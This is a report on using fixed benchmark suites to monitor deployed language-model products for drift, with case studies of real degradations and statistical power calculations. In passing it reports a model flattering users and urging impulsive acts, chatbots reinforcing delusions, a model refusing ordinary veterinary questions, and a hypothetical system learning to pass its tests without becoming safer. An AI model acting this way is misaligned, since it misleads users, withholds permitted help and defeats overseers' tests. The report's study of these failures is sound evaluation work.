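# Static benchmark suites as continuous tests of deployed AI systems

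## What is a static benchmark suite, and what does continuous evaluation require?

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is a set of tasks with rules for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models, find weaknesses and track progress. A static benchmark suite combines many such tasks, and often several ways of scoring them, in one fixed collection. Each item in the suite, meaning one question or task with its scoring rule, stays the same from run to run. GLUE, an influential suite from 2018, combined nine English language-understanding tasks. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 283 benchmarks, covering general abilities, particular fields such as law and chemistry, and particular concerns such as safety.

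A company that builds a product on a language model has to measure the whole deployed system, which consists of the model, its prompts, the tools it can call, the software that retrieves documents for it, the filters on its input and output, and the servers that run it all. Each of these parts can change while the product is in use, and so can the users' requests and the facts they ask about. Drift is change over time in a system's behaviour or inputs. Continuous evaluation is the repeated measurement of a deployed system, mainly to catch drift before it does much harm.

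A static suite is attractive for this purpose because it already exists and a computer can score it. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued with a draft guideline in January 2026, describes automated benchmarks as a common instrument, especially useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but adds that they cannot meet every evaluation objective. Evaluators also have no agreed alternative for testing whole products. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) observes that a large share of evaluation research has concerned models, although people use applications built on top of them. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that evaluators in an international network broadly agreed that they should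 test systems but had no settled practice for doing so.

### HELM: scenarios, prompts and metrics

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) presents HELM, a benchmark suite built at Stanford University to make language models easier to understand and compare. HELM is a good example of a large suite because its designers wrote down what they chose to measure and what they left out. Each evaluation combines a scenario, an adaptation method and a metric.

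A scenario represents something people might want a model to do, such as answering questions or summarising news. In practice it is a list of items, each with an input and one or more reference answers. One anatomy item is a four-option question about the term for the body's ability to maintain its normal state, with "homeostasis" marked as correct.

Adaptation is the step that gets a general-purpose model to answer those items. Liang and colleagues did this by prompting. Each prompt contained up to five solved examples followed by the new question, a method called five-shot prompting. Every model received the same prompts. Liang and colleagues deliberately kept them simple and generic, accepting that more elaborate prompting would have produced higher scores.

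A metric turns the model's output into a number. HELM has seven categories of metric:

- Accuracy is the usual score for the task, for instance the share of answers that match the reference.
- Calibration compares a model's stated probabilities with how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model labels 1,000 sentences as toxic with probability 0.7 each, about 700 of them should be toxic.
- Robustness is the worst score across altered copies of an item, for example copies with typing errors.
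- Fairness covers changes in the score when the dialect or the group mentioned in the text changes, and gaps in accuracy between groups.
- Bias concerns how unevenly the generated text mentions social groups or ties them to stereotypes.
- Toxicity is the share of generated text that an automatic classifier flags as abusive.
- Efficiency covers the time and resources that a model needs.

The 2022 suite had 42 scenarios. Liang and colleagues aimed to compute all seven metrics on 16 core scenarios, while the other 26 targeted narrower matters such as reasoning, memorised copyrighted text and disinformation. The team measured 98 of the 112 possible pairs of core scenario and metric. Most of the 14 missing pairs make no sense. For example, a scenario in which the model only picks an option produces no free text to check for toxicity. For the rest, the team doubted that the measurement would be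 valid.

The suite was run on 30 models from 12 organisations. Before that, the average model had results on only 17.9% of the core scenarios, and some prominent models had been tested on no datasets in common. The evaluation raised average coverage to 96%. It took 4,939 runs, each of one model on one scenario, and 17.4 million queries. Fees for commercial APIs, through which companies sell access to their models, came to $38,001, and the open models used about 19,500 hours of GPU time. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 accounted for roughly 600,000 of the queries and $9,337 of the fees.

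### A test of models

Liang and colleagues stated that the object of evaluation in HELM was "the language model, not a scenario-specific system". The distinction matters because, before HELM, some developers had reported scores on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense inference, after training the model further on the task, while others had reported scores from prompting alone. A difference between two such scores mixes the quality of the model with the effort put into adapting it. If every model gets the same items and the same prompts, that effort is equal, and a reader can attribute more of the difference to the models.

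One of HELM's results shows how much the prompting method matters. OPT, a 175-billion-parameter model from Meta, scored 79.1% on HellaSwag when each answer option appeared in a separate prompt without examples. On the same questions, it scored 30.2%, close to guessing, when all the options appeared together in one five-shot prompt. The best format also differed between models, so a standard prompt favours some of them. Liang and colleagues warned that a model with poor scores in HELM might do well in other conditions.

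A company with a product needs to test its prompt, which its engineers have usually fitted to one model and one task, in combination with that model, the retrieval software and the filters. HELM's standard conditions exclude the custom prompt, retrieval software and filters by design. HELM also doesn't measure reliability, security or maintainability, which Liang and colleagues say an evaluator can judge only with knowledge of the broader system, or user experience, which they say depends on the social setting. They left these out because they wanted metrics that would apply to any model reached through text alone.

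HELM was static in that each release had fixed items and scoring rules, but its designers called it a living benchmark and meant to keep adding scenarios, metrics and models. It has been in maintenance mode since June 2026 under its *Maintenance Mode Policy*. The results were also tied to the time of testing, because several of the 30 models were live commercial services that their owners could update. The team recorded when it queried each one and assumed that nothing changed during the evaluation. Liang and colleagues encouraged others to track such changes over time.

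### Benchmark comparison, regression testing and monitoring

Developers of a deployed system test one product repeatedly as it changes, whereas HELM's designers put 30 models through one evaluation. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, studied an analytics agent, a system in which a language model answers questions about data by reasoning in steps and calling tools. The agent has tens of thousands of monthly users. Its developers re-test it as they change its models, prompts and tools, using a central benchmark of 519 questions that internal analysts wrote. An automatic grader marks each answer as pass or fail. The study drew on 574 runs of that benchmark over 52 days, about 11 a day.

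Continuous evaluation is mostly regression testing, the software engineering practice of re-running chosen tests after a change to see whether something that used to work has broken. *CASPER* (2026), a paper on selecting such tests for products built on language models, describes the practice as well established for ordinary software but harder when a language model is involved. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) gave the main reason in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*. A single failed test in ordinary software points to a bug, but a language model commonly changes some of its individual answers after an update, even when the update is an improvement. They proposed judging regressions on slices, which are named subsets of items that share some property, and raising an alarm only when a slice's score moves past a threshold.

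*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes a frozen regression suite that combines items for the product's main tasks with items based on past failures. The suite should run automatically whenever the team changes the model, the prompt templates or the retrieval method, or makes a major update to the documents the system searches. The team then compares the results with the earlier baseline and accepts the change or rolls it back.

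A release gate turns that decision into a rule that the change is not released unless the results meet a set threshold. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that writes backend code, whose gate could require a pass rate above 95% on database code, correct formatting in every structured output, and no security violations. The gate would block an update that failed on security even if its overall average were high.

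*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and a review of 87 papers, defines monitoring as any type of measurement after a system has gone into at least partial operation. That definition would include re-running a benchmark after release. The term is more useful if it means only measuring a system on its real traffic while people use it, because real traffic contains requests that no test author thought of. The report lists six things to monitor: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is stable, how it serves the people who use it, its security, its compliance with rules, and its large-scale effects. A suite like HELM bears mainly on the first.

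*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) assigns known failures to tests before release, and new failures and shifts in use to monitoring afterwards, but notes that these two halves of continuous evaluation can share some checks. A rule that every answer must be valid JSON, a standard data format, can check answers to both test items and live requests.

| Activity | What stays fixed | What varies | When it runs | Decision it serves |
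|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark comparison | Items, scoring rules, prompt format | The model | When a new model or a new edition of the suite appears | Which model to choose or to study further |
| Regression testing | Chosen items, scoring rules, thresholds | The version of the deployed system | After a change, and on a schedule if a provider may change the model unannounced | Release, repair or roll back |
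| Monitoring | Measures and alarm rules | Users' requests, the outside world, and often the system too | While people use the system | Whether to investigate or step in, and what to add to the tests |

A suite is just a collection of items and rules, so a team can take one made for comparing models and run it after every change to a product. Whether the results can support a decision to release or roll back depends on several properties that the suite's designers may never have needed.

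### Five requirements for a continuous test

A continuous test has to detect real changes, remain useful after many runs, reflect actual use, cost little enough to repeat, and give results that stay comparable over time.

Differences are harder to detect between versions of one product than between models from different companies. On TruthfulQA, a HELM scenario about common misconceptions, the best model scored 62.0% and the runner-up 36.2%, a gap that even a coarse test would detect. Two successive versions of one product may differ by only a point or two. Language models also vary from run to run. When Chishti and colleagues gave several models the same prompts three to five times each, some answers passed every check on one run and failed on another. They had no principled way to set their thresholds, and they note that strict thresholds raise false alarms while lenient ones miss serious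 regressions. An average can also stay level while one slice improves and another gets worse, so a test has to be sensitive to changes in the slices that matter as well as overall.

Tests can also lose their value over time. In 2019, a year after GLUE's release, systems built on the language model BERT overtook the human score on it, and researchers released a harder successor, SuperGLUE. Saturation like this occurs when scores are so near the maximum that the suite no longer distinguishes one system from another. Contamination occurs when test items or close copies of them were in a model's training data, so a good score may reflect memory. Liang and colleagues could not rule out contamination for most of their 30 models because they lacked access to the training data. Frequent re-runs may also make a suite less useful, since a team that sees the same failed items eleven times a day can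 end up fixing those items and little else.

A benchmark may also fail to match how people use the deployed system. For example, one of HELM's core scenarios includes a task that involves sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories, with items such as a complaint about a declined online purchase. A bank's customer-service assistant also has to look up the current policy, ask follow-up questions and refuse certain requests, and its customers may ask about a card that did not exist when the items were written. Rao and colleagues note that models embedded in larger systems and workflows present cases that benchmarks do not currently measure. A test that a company writes itself can still have this problem. The 519 questions for the analytics agent came from the company's own analysts and contain no user data, so their likeness to real requests depends on the analysts' judgement.

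Time and expense matter more when the test has to run often. A full run of the analytics agent's benchmark takes about three hours, so 11 runs a day would take about 33 hours. Running all of HELM 11 times a day would have cost over $100,000 daily at the 2022 price for text-davinci-002, although later papers listed on Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* page describe cheaper ways to run the suite. Ordinary software teams save money by running only the tests that a code change could affect. She and Lin point out that this approach does not carry over directly, because developers cannot tell from a change to an agent which questions it will affect. A reworded prompt, for example, could alter the answer to any of them.

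A team can say that a product is better or worse than it was in the spring only if its scores are comparable over time. If the score rises from 70% to 74% after the team replaces a third of the test items, the system may have improved or the new items may be easier. *GRAFITE* (2026), which presents a platform for continuous testing of language models, argues that constantly changing benchmarks are poorly suited to measuring absolute progress. The scoring method must also stay the same. Many teams use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another system's output, and a new version of the judge can change the scores even when the product has not changed.

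Some of these requirements conflict. Fresh items keep a suite from becoming less informative with reuse and keep it close to what users currently ask, but each replacement makes new scores less comparable with earlier ones. Using fewer items makes frequent runs practical, but it also makes each score noisier, so small regressions are harder to detect.

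## What changes after deployment, and have fixed tests caught it?

A product built on a language model can change even if its developers do nothing, because another company often controls the model and its servers, and users decide what to ask. The changes fall into six kinds:

- A provider replaces the model behind an API. In January 2026 Together AI, a company that hosts models, redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model about twice its size. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, matched a sudden change in the outputs to an entry in the company's changelog.
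- Developers edit a prompt or a tool. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, list three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X got a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message. Two were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update.
- Servers run the model incorrectly. In August 2025 a fault at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, put stray Thai or Chinese characters into some replies to English questions, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*.
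- Users bring new kinds of request. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of a year earlier.
- Facts go out of date. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that finished its training in January and knows nothing of software libraries released in March.
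- The system learns during use, so that its parameters change in response to its users. The same assistant might learn that most people who argue with a refusal have a legitimate purpose, and start to refuse less. In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that this kind of learning had not yet reached the most advanced models at scale.

Re-running a fixed suite can reveal changes to the model, prompts, tools or servers if the items exercise the part that changed. It can't reveal that users have started asking for something new, because the items stay the same. The score can become misleading when facts change, because an outdated answer key marks current answers wrong and last year's answers right. A system that learns during use might also learn from the tests, and get better at passing them without getting safer.

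### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) showed early on that the same questions can produce very different scores a few months apart. At the time, OpenAI offered March and June 2023 versions of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers sent all four versions the same questions on eight tasks, using the default system prompt and a temperature (the setting that controls randomness) of 0.1. They recorded a main score for each task, the length of the replies, and the share of questions on which the March and June versions gave different final answers.

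| Task | What counts | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? (1,000 questions) | Correct answer | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| How many "happy numbers" are in this range? (500) | Correct answer | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions (100) | Direct answer | 21.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| Programming problems (50) | Whole reply runs and passes | 52.0% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 2.0% |
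| The same programming problems | Code passes once extra text is gone | 52.0% | 70.0% | 46.0% | 48.0% |

A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits leads to 1.

GPT-4 answered 97.6% of 1,506 opinion-poll questions in March but only 22.1% in June. Its accuracy on a US medical licensing exam fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed, so the June version had corrected some old mistakes and made more new ones. Random variation between runs explains little of this, since GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its poll answers between March and June, while two runs of the same version disagreed on only 2.8% (March) or 7.0% (June).

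Many enthusiasts already believed that GPT-4 had got worse, and the study seemed to confirm it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that the study showed a change in behaviour but not a loss of capability. Capability is what a model can do given a suitable prompt, and behaviour is what it does in response to a particular prompt. A model gets its capabilities from a months-long initial training run that developers don't repeat. They regularly fine-tune the model afterwards, which is cheaper and strongly affects its behaviour.

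In the first version of the study, every number in the prime test was prime, so the right answer was always yes. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly every number prime and the June version called nearly every number composite, while GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. In most cases, none of the four model versions carried out the divisions needed to check whether a number was prime. A test made only of primes can therefore make a change in a model's default guess look like a severe loss of mathematical ability.

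Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and the figures in the table come from that larger set. GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The two teams' results probably differ because they chose different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and more than half of the composites in that range are even. The March version could correctly classify even numbers and multiples of five, but Narayanan and Kapoor had removed such easy cases. The drop also depended on the prompt. Without an instruction to think step by step, the March and June versions scored 59.6% and 51.0%. With the instruction, the March version wrote 638 characters on average and gained 24 points, while the June version did not follow it and wrote about four characters.

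The 42-point drop in GPT-4's code score has a simpler explanation. The June version put formatting marks around its programs, which led an automatic judge to reject the whole reply. When Chen and colleagues stripped the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed, up from 52% in March.

The fixed test showed that GPT-4 had changed, but people understood the change only after they had read the answers, varied the prompt, added other test items and scored the code in a second way. In a summary that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) asked whether such a score measures something intrinsic to the model or is an artefact of the prompt. Product developers need to know which it is before they choose a repair, because a few lines of code can strip formatting marks but can't restore a lost ability.

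A change in a model's behaviour can still matter. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that it may break software built on the model's API. In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia scored 1.2% with GPT-4 in March and 37.8% in June. In one of the March failures, GPT-4 had found the right answer, but the agent's software couldn't parse the format.

### Changes under an unchanged name

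Chen and colleagues compared versions that OpenAI had labelled as different, while later studies looked for changes in a model that keeps its name. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how chatbots respond to a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They ran 14 conversations of 20 turns each through OpenAI's gpt-5-chat-latest in October 2025, and compared the results with those an earlier benchmark project got from the same starting prompts in August. In August, negative behaviour such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion was about ten times as common as positive behaviour such as pushing back. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed.

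GPT-4o gave roughly the same results on both dates, so a difference in procedure is less likely to explain the reversal. But 14 conversations is a small sample, and Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that the provider can give updated versions the same name.

More specific model names don't guarantee constant behaviour either. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), a replication of a study on moral dilemmas, tested the same saved version of GPT-4o with an identical prompt on 5 and 14 March. The model answered "Yes" 30.3% of the time on the first day and 14% on the second, although the rate was steady within each session. The paper attributes the difference to changes in the serving software.

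*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026 under the same model identifier. The effect of option order on the model's answers roughly halved, while the effect of changing the verb in the question stayed the same to three decimal places. The model also began refusing two veterinary questions. A team that tracked only the effect of the verb would have missed both changes.

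A provider can also withdraw a model, which ends its series of test results. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models screen startup pitches for an investor. The founders differed only in name and university. The study made 248,400 calls over 13 months. The first round, in September 2025, tested four models. A year later, providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the service that the audit used. The fourth still favoured founders from elite universities, but by about a fifth less than before. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of retirement, in documents they could edit at any time.

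*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) had a similar problem on a shorter timescale. Four of its eight endpoints, the addresses where providers serve particular models, disappeared within ten weeks. When an endpoint disappears, a team can still compare new scores with its old records, but it can't run the old model on a new item or check whether a surprising old score was a fluke.

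The way a test is run can also make results differ between two dates. *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (2026) investigated an apparent shift over time by running the test under two sets of settings on the same day, with the same model identifier and scoring. The results differed, so the paper doesn't attribute the shift to a change by the provider. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), chatbots' ratings differed more from one day to the next than between two runs on the same day, probably because the researchers shuffled the items each day.

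Kaplan recommends a null test, in which an evaluator takes two samples from an unchanged model and checks that the measured difference is about zero. Chen and colleagues' repeated runs of GPT-3.5 are close to a null test, but Kaplan found that none of the earlier drift studies stated how small a change it could detect.

Kaplan's own experiments also show that the choice of settings can affect whether a test catches harmful behaviour. When it could reason before answering, a model fine-tuned on medical advice that was up to three quarters harmful gave answers indistinguishable from those of a model fine-tuned only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share rose. A product team that tests with reasoning on and later switches it off to save money could expose users to a change that its tests missed.

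### Cheap change detectors

A project called DailyBench tried to catch such changes by running a version of HELM Lite on five models four times a day. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) report that it stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A company with one product could easily pay that, but an outside group monitoring hundreds of endpoints would pay hundreds of dollars a day at the same rate.

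A cheaper approach checks only whether the model's outputs still follow the same statistical pattern, not whether the answers are right. Model equality testing, a method from 2025, compares samples of text from two dates in this way. Chauvin and colleagues used it with 25 prompts and replies of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words).

Their own method, log-probability tracking, needs only one token. Before a model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could produce, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities. The procedure is as follows:

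1. Send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log probabilities. Repeat this several times to get a reference sample.
2. Do the same at a later date.
3. Average each token's log probability within each sample, and take the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages.
4. Pool the responses, split them at random into two groups many times, and count how often a random split gives a difference at least as large. If it rarely does, the model or its servers have probably changed.

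The random splits are necessary because log probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, partly because a server processes other customers' requests at the same time.

To compare the methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five open models, some with as little as one step of fine-tuning. They scored each method on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, repeated runs of 100 algebra questions from the MMLU benchmark scored 0.878, and model equality testing scored 0.670. Hourly checks for a year at GPT-4.1 prices would cost $0.14 with log-probability tracking, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with model equality testing.

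The team then watched 189 endpoints from ten providers for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. It found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The changes remain unconfirmed because two of the providers the team contacted didn't reply and two others declined to give details.

Chauvin and colleagues (2026) developed a method that needs only the text of the reply, because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. The method uses prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely first token. If the model's scores for the two tokens differ by *d*, and the temperature is *T*, the model picks the higher-scoring one of the pair with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*d*/*T*)). At a temperature of 0.01, a perfect tie gives 50% and a gap of 0.05 gives 99.3%, so a tiny change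 to the model can greatly change how often each token appears.

Prompts that produce more than one answer at the lowest temperature are easy to find on most endpoints. The researchers sent random short prompts three times each at that setting and kept those whose answers varied. They then monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days, sending up to five of these prompts three times each day.

With two tied tokens, three replies will all agree one time in four even if nothing has changed, so the result from one prompt on one day is weak evidence of a change. The team averaged over the prompts and counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. It found eight. A provider's changelog directly confirmed only one of them, the Together AI replacement. Hourly monitoring would cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year.

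These detectors can't distinguish an improvement from a regression, or a new model from a new graphics card. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using an alarm as a trigger for fuller tests. That seems the best use for them, because a provider that often adjusts its servers could otherwise set off many alarms about changes no user would notice.

### Failures that reached users

OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of seven changes that made their products worse. The accounts can't show how often fixed tests catch harmful changes, since a change that fails a test may never reach users. They also come from the companies responsible and include few test scores. But they do include dates and some detail about why the tests didn't prevent each problem.

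| Change | Reached users | Fix or rollback | What could have exposed it before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: new version | 24–25 April 2025 | 28 April | Items that measure flattery and excessive agreement |
| Claude: some requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | Many test requests through the live routing system |
| Claude: corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | A check for unexpected characters on the affected servers |
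| Claude: faulty selection of tokens | 26 August 2025 | 4 September, and 12 September for one model | Tests under the particular server conditions that triggered it |
| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | Internal tests did show a slight loss |
| Claude Code: loss of earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | A session that continues after an idle hour |
| Claude Code: limits on the length of replies | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | A broader set of evaluations |

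The GPT-4o update made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. In the company's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

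OpenAI had tested the update in four ways. It ran fixed test sets on subjects such as maths, coding, personality and general usefulness. It also ran safety tests, which mostly concerned harm by malicious users but included some questions on topics such as suicide and health. Experts talked to the model, and a small number of users tried it in a live comparison with the old version. The results of the fixed tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version.

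None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on release tracked sycophancy, although the company's published guidelines for its models discourage it. Some of the experts had said that the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users, which it later called "the wrong call".

The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, two days after the update had reached everyone. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began to restore the previous version on Monday. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the matter, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good, to give hands-on testing more weight, and to announce even subtle updates. Running the old test sets more often would probably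 not have helped, because they lacked items that tested for sycophancy.

Anthropic's faults in August and September 2025 were different because the model itself had not changed. The company's checks before a release included benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers, and an initial deployment to a small group. When the routing fault began, it affected only 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Even if all those requests had produced wrong answers, a benchmark score would have fallen by less than one point. Anthropic adds that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a damaged response could still pass.

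A change detector that sends one query an hour might well have missed the fault too. Its queries would have gone to the wrong server only about once in five days, and the rule that a shift must last four days would have filtered out such a brief one.

Some users were affected much more than the average suggests, because once the system had sent a person's request to the wrong server, it tended to send their follow-up requests there too. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased the number going to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

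The token-selection fault shows how hard such problems can be to reproduce. The same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next, depending on unrelated operations or on whether a debugging tool was running. Anthropic had used a workaround for a related bug since December 2024. Its engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause, but this exposed a deeper error in the software that prepares the model's code for Google's chips.

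Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic struggled to distinguish the first complaints from normal variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. The repairs took time too, and Anthropic's status log, *Model output quality* (2025), records that the company linked a fault to one more model, Opus 3, on 12 September and closed the incident on 17 September.

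Anthropic concluded that it had "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations". It promised evaluations that more reliably distinguish working servers from broken ones, better tools for investigating complaints, and quality tests that run continuously on production systems. These continuous tests would send a fixed set of questions through the same routing as customers' requests, which matters more here than the choice of questions.

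Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three more changes, from March and April 2026. They affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API, so a benchmark that queried the model through the API would not have detected them.

For the first change, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning because long waits made the program seem frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results on most tasks but much shorter waits, and the company judged this a good trade. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change after about a month. The tests had detected the drop in quality, but they couldn't measure how much customers would mind it.

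The second change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program kept deleting it on every later turn, so Claude forgot why it had taken earlier steps and repeated itself. The faulty code passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Few of these checks would involve leaving a session idle for an hour. Two unrelated internal experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce, and the company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

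The third change was a line in the system prompt that told Claude to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in most final responses. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed individual lines from the prompt to see the effect of each and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic immediately removed the line about word limits.

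Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported users' complaints on 14 April, nine days before Anthropic explained the problems. Fortune (2026) later quoted a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD who had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic had been investigating complaints since early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the tool reproduced the problems. The changes had affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline.

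Anthropic has since promised to run a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to make releases more gradual when a change might reduce quality. It also wants more of its staff to use the exact version customers get. The broader suite would probably have caught the length limit, since it is likely to include the evaluation that later exposed the problem. It would have caught the bug in idle sessions only if someone had thought to include a long pause in a test.

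## How small a drop in quality can a fixed suite detect?

The evaluation that exposed the word limit in Claude Code showed a 3% drop. On a suite of a few hundred items, a drop that small may be due to chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the standard statistical tools for telling a real difference from a random one. Miller treats the items in a suite as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of similar items. A score is then an estimate, like the result of an opinion poll, and its standard error is roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the true value.

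### The standard error of a pass rate

If a system would pass a share *p* of all such items, its score on one randomly drawn item is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. The variance of that score is *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging over *n* independent items divides the variance by *n*, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Suppose the analytics agent with the 519-item benchmark passes 70% of its items. The standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/519), or 2.0 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the true pass rate probably lies between 66% and 74%.

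Now the team changes a prompt and runs the benchmark again. If the two runs were independent samples, each with its own items, their variances would add, and the standard error of the difference would be √2 × 2.0, or 2.8 points. A test at the 5% level, which raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed, would flag only differences larger than 1.96 standard errors, or 5.6 points.

A true drop of exactly 5.6 points would cross that line only half the time, because chance makes the observed drop smaller than the true drop as often as it makes it larger. A test's power is the probability that it detects a real drop. For 80% power, the true drop has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond the line. The smallest drop the team can reliably detect is therefore (1.96 + 0.84) × 2.8, or about 8 points, which means 41 more failures among 519 items.

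### Comparing the same items

In regression testing, both versions get the same items, so the team can compare them item by item. Most items have the same outcome with both versions and don't affect the difference in pass rate. Suppose 52 of the 519 items (10%) change outcome. Some are negative flips, which the old version passed and the new one fails, and the rest are repairs. The drop in the pass rate is the number of negative flips minus the number of repairs, divided by 519.

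If the new version is as good as the old one, each change of outcome is equally likely to be a negative flip or a repair. The variance of the difference is then the share of items that change divided by *n*. This gives a standard error of √(0.10/519), or 1.4 points, and a smallest detectable drop of 2.8 × 1.4, or about 4 points. A drop of that size could consist of 36 negative flips and 16 repairs.

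Pairing halves the smallest detectable drop because a sample with many hard items lowers both scores about equally, so the effect cancels in the difference. If the two sets of outcomes were unrelated, each with a 70% pass rate, they would disagree on 42% of items (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), and pairing would not help. The table gives the smallest drop, in percentage points, that a team can detect with 80% power at the 5% significance level.

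| Items that change outcome | 100 items | 519 items | 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 13 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| 42% (same as independent samples) | 18 | 8.0 | 4.1 |

With 519 items, 10% of which switch between correct and incorrect, the team would detect a true 3-point drop 58% of the time. If it applied the formula for independent samples to the same results, it would detect that drop only about 3% of the time, because the observed drop would have to exceed 5.6 points. The routing fault at Anthropic could have lowered a score by at most 0.8 points when it began. Detecting a drop that small would take about 12,300 items if 10% of them switched.

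Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues used a paired test at Amazon to check whether cheaper ways of running a model had made it worse (*When LLMs get significantly worse*, 2026). Their test, adapted from McNemar's (1947), ignores items whose outcome didn't change. It calculates the probability that a fair coin, tossed once for each remaining item, would give at least as many heads as there are negative flips. The test is one-sided, so it checks only for drops. In the 519-item example, a one-sided test would lower the smallest detectable drop from 3.9 to 3.5 points.

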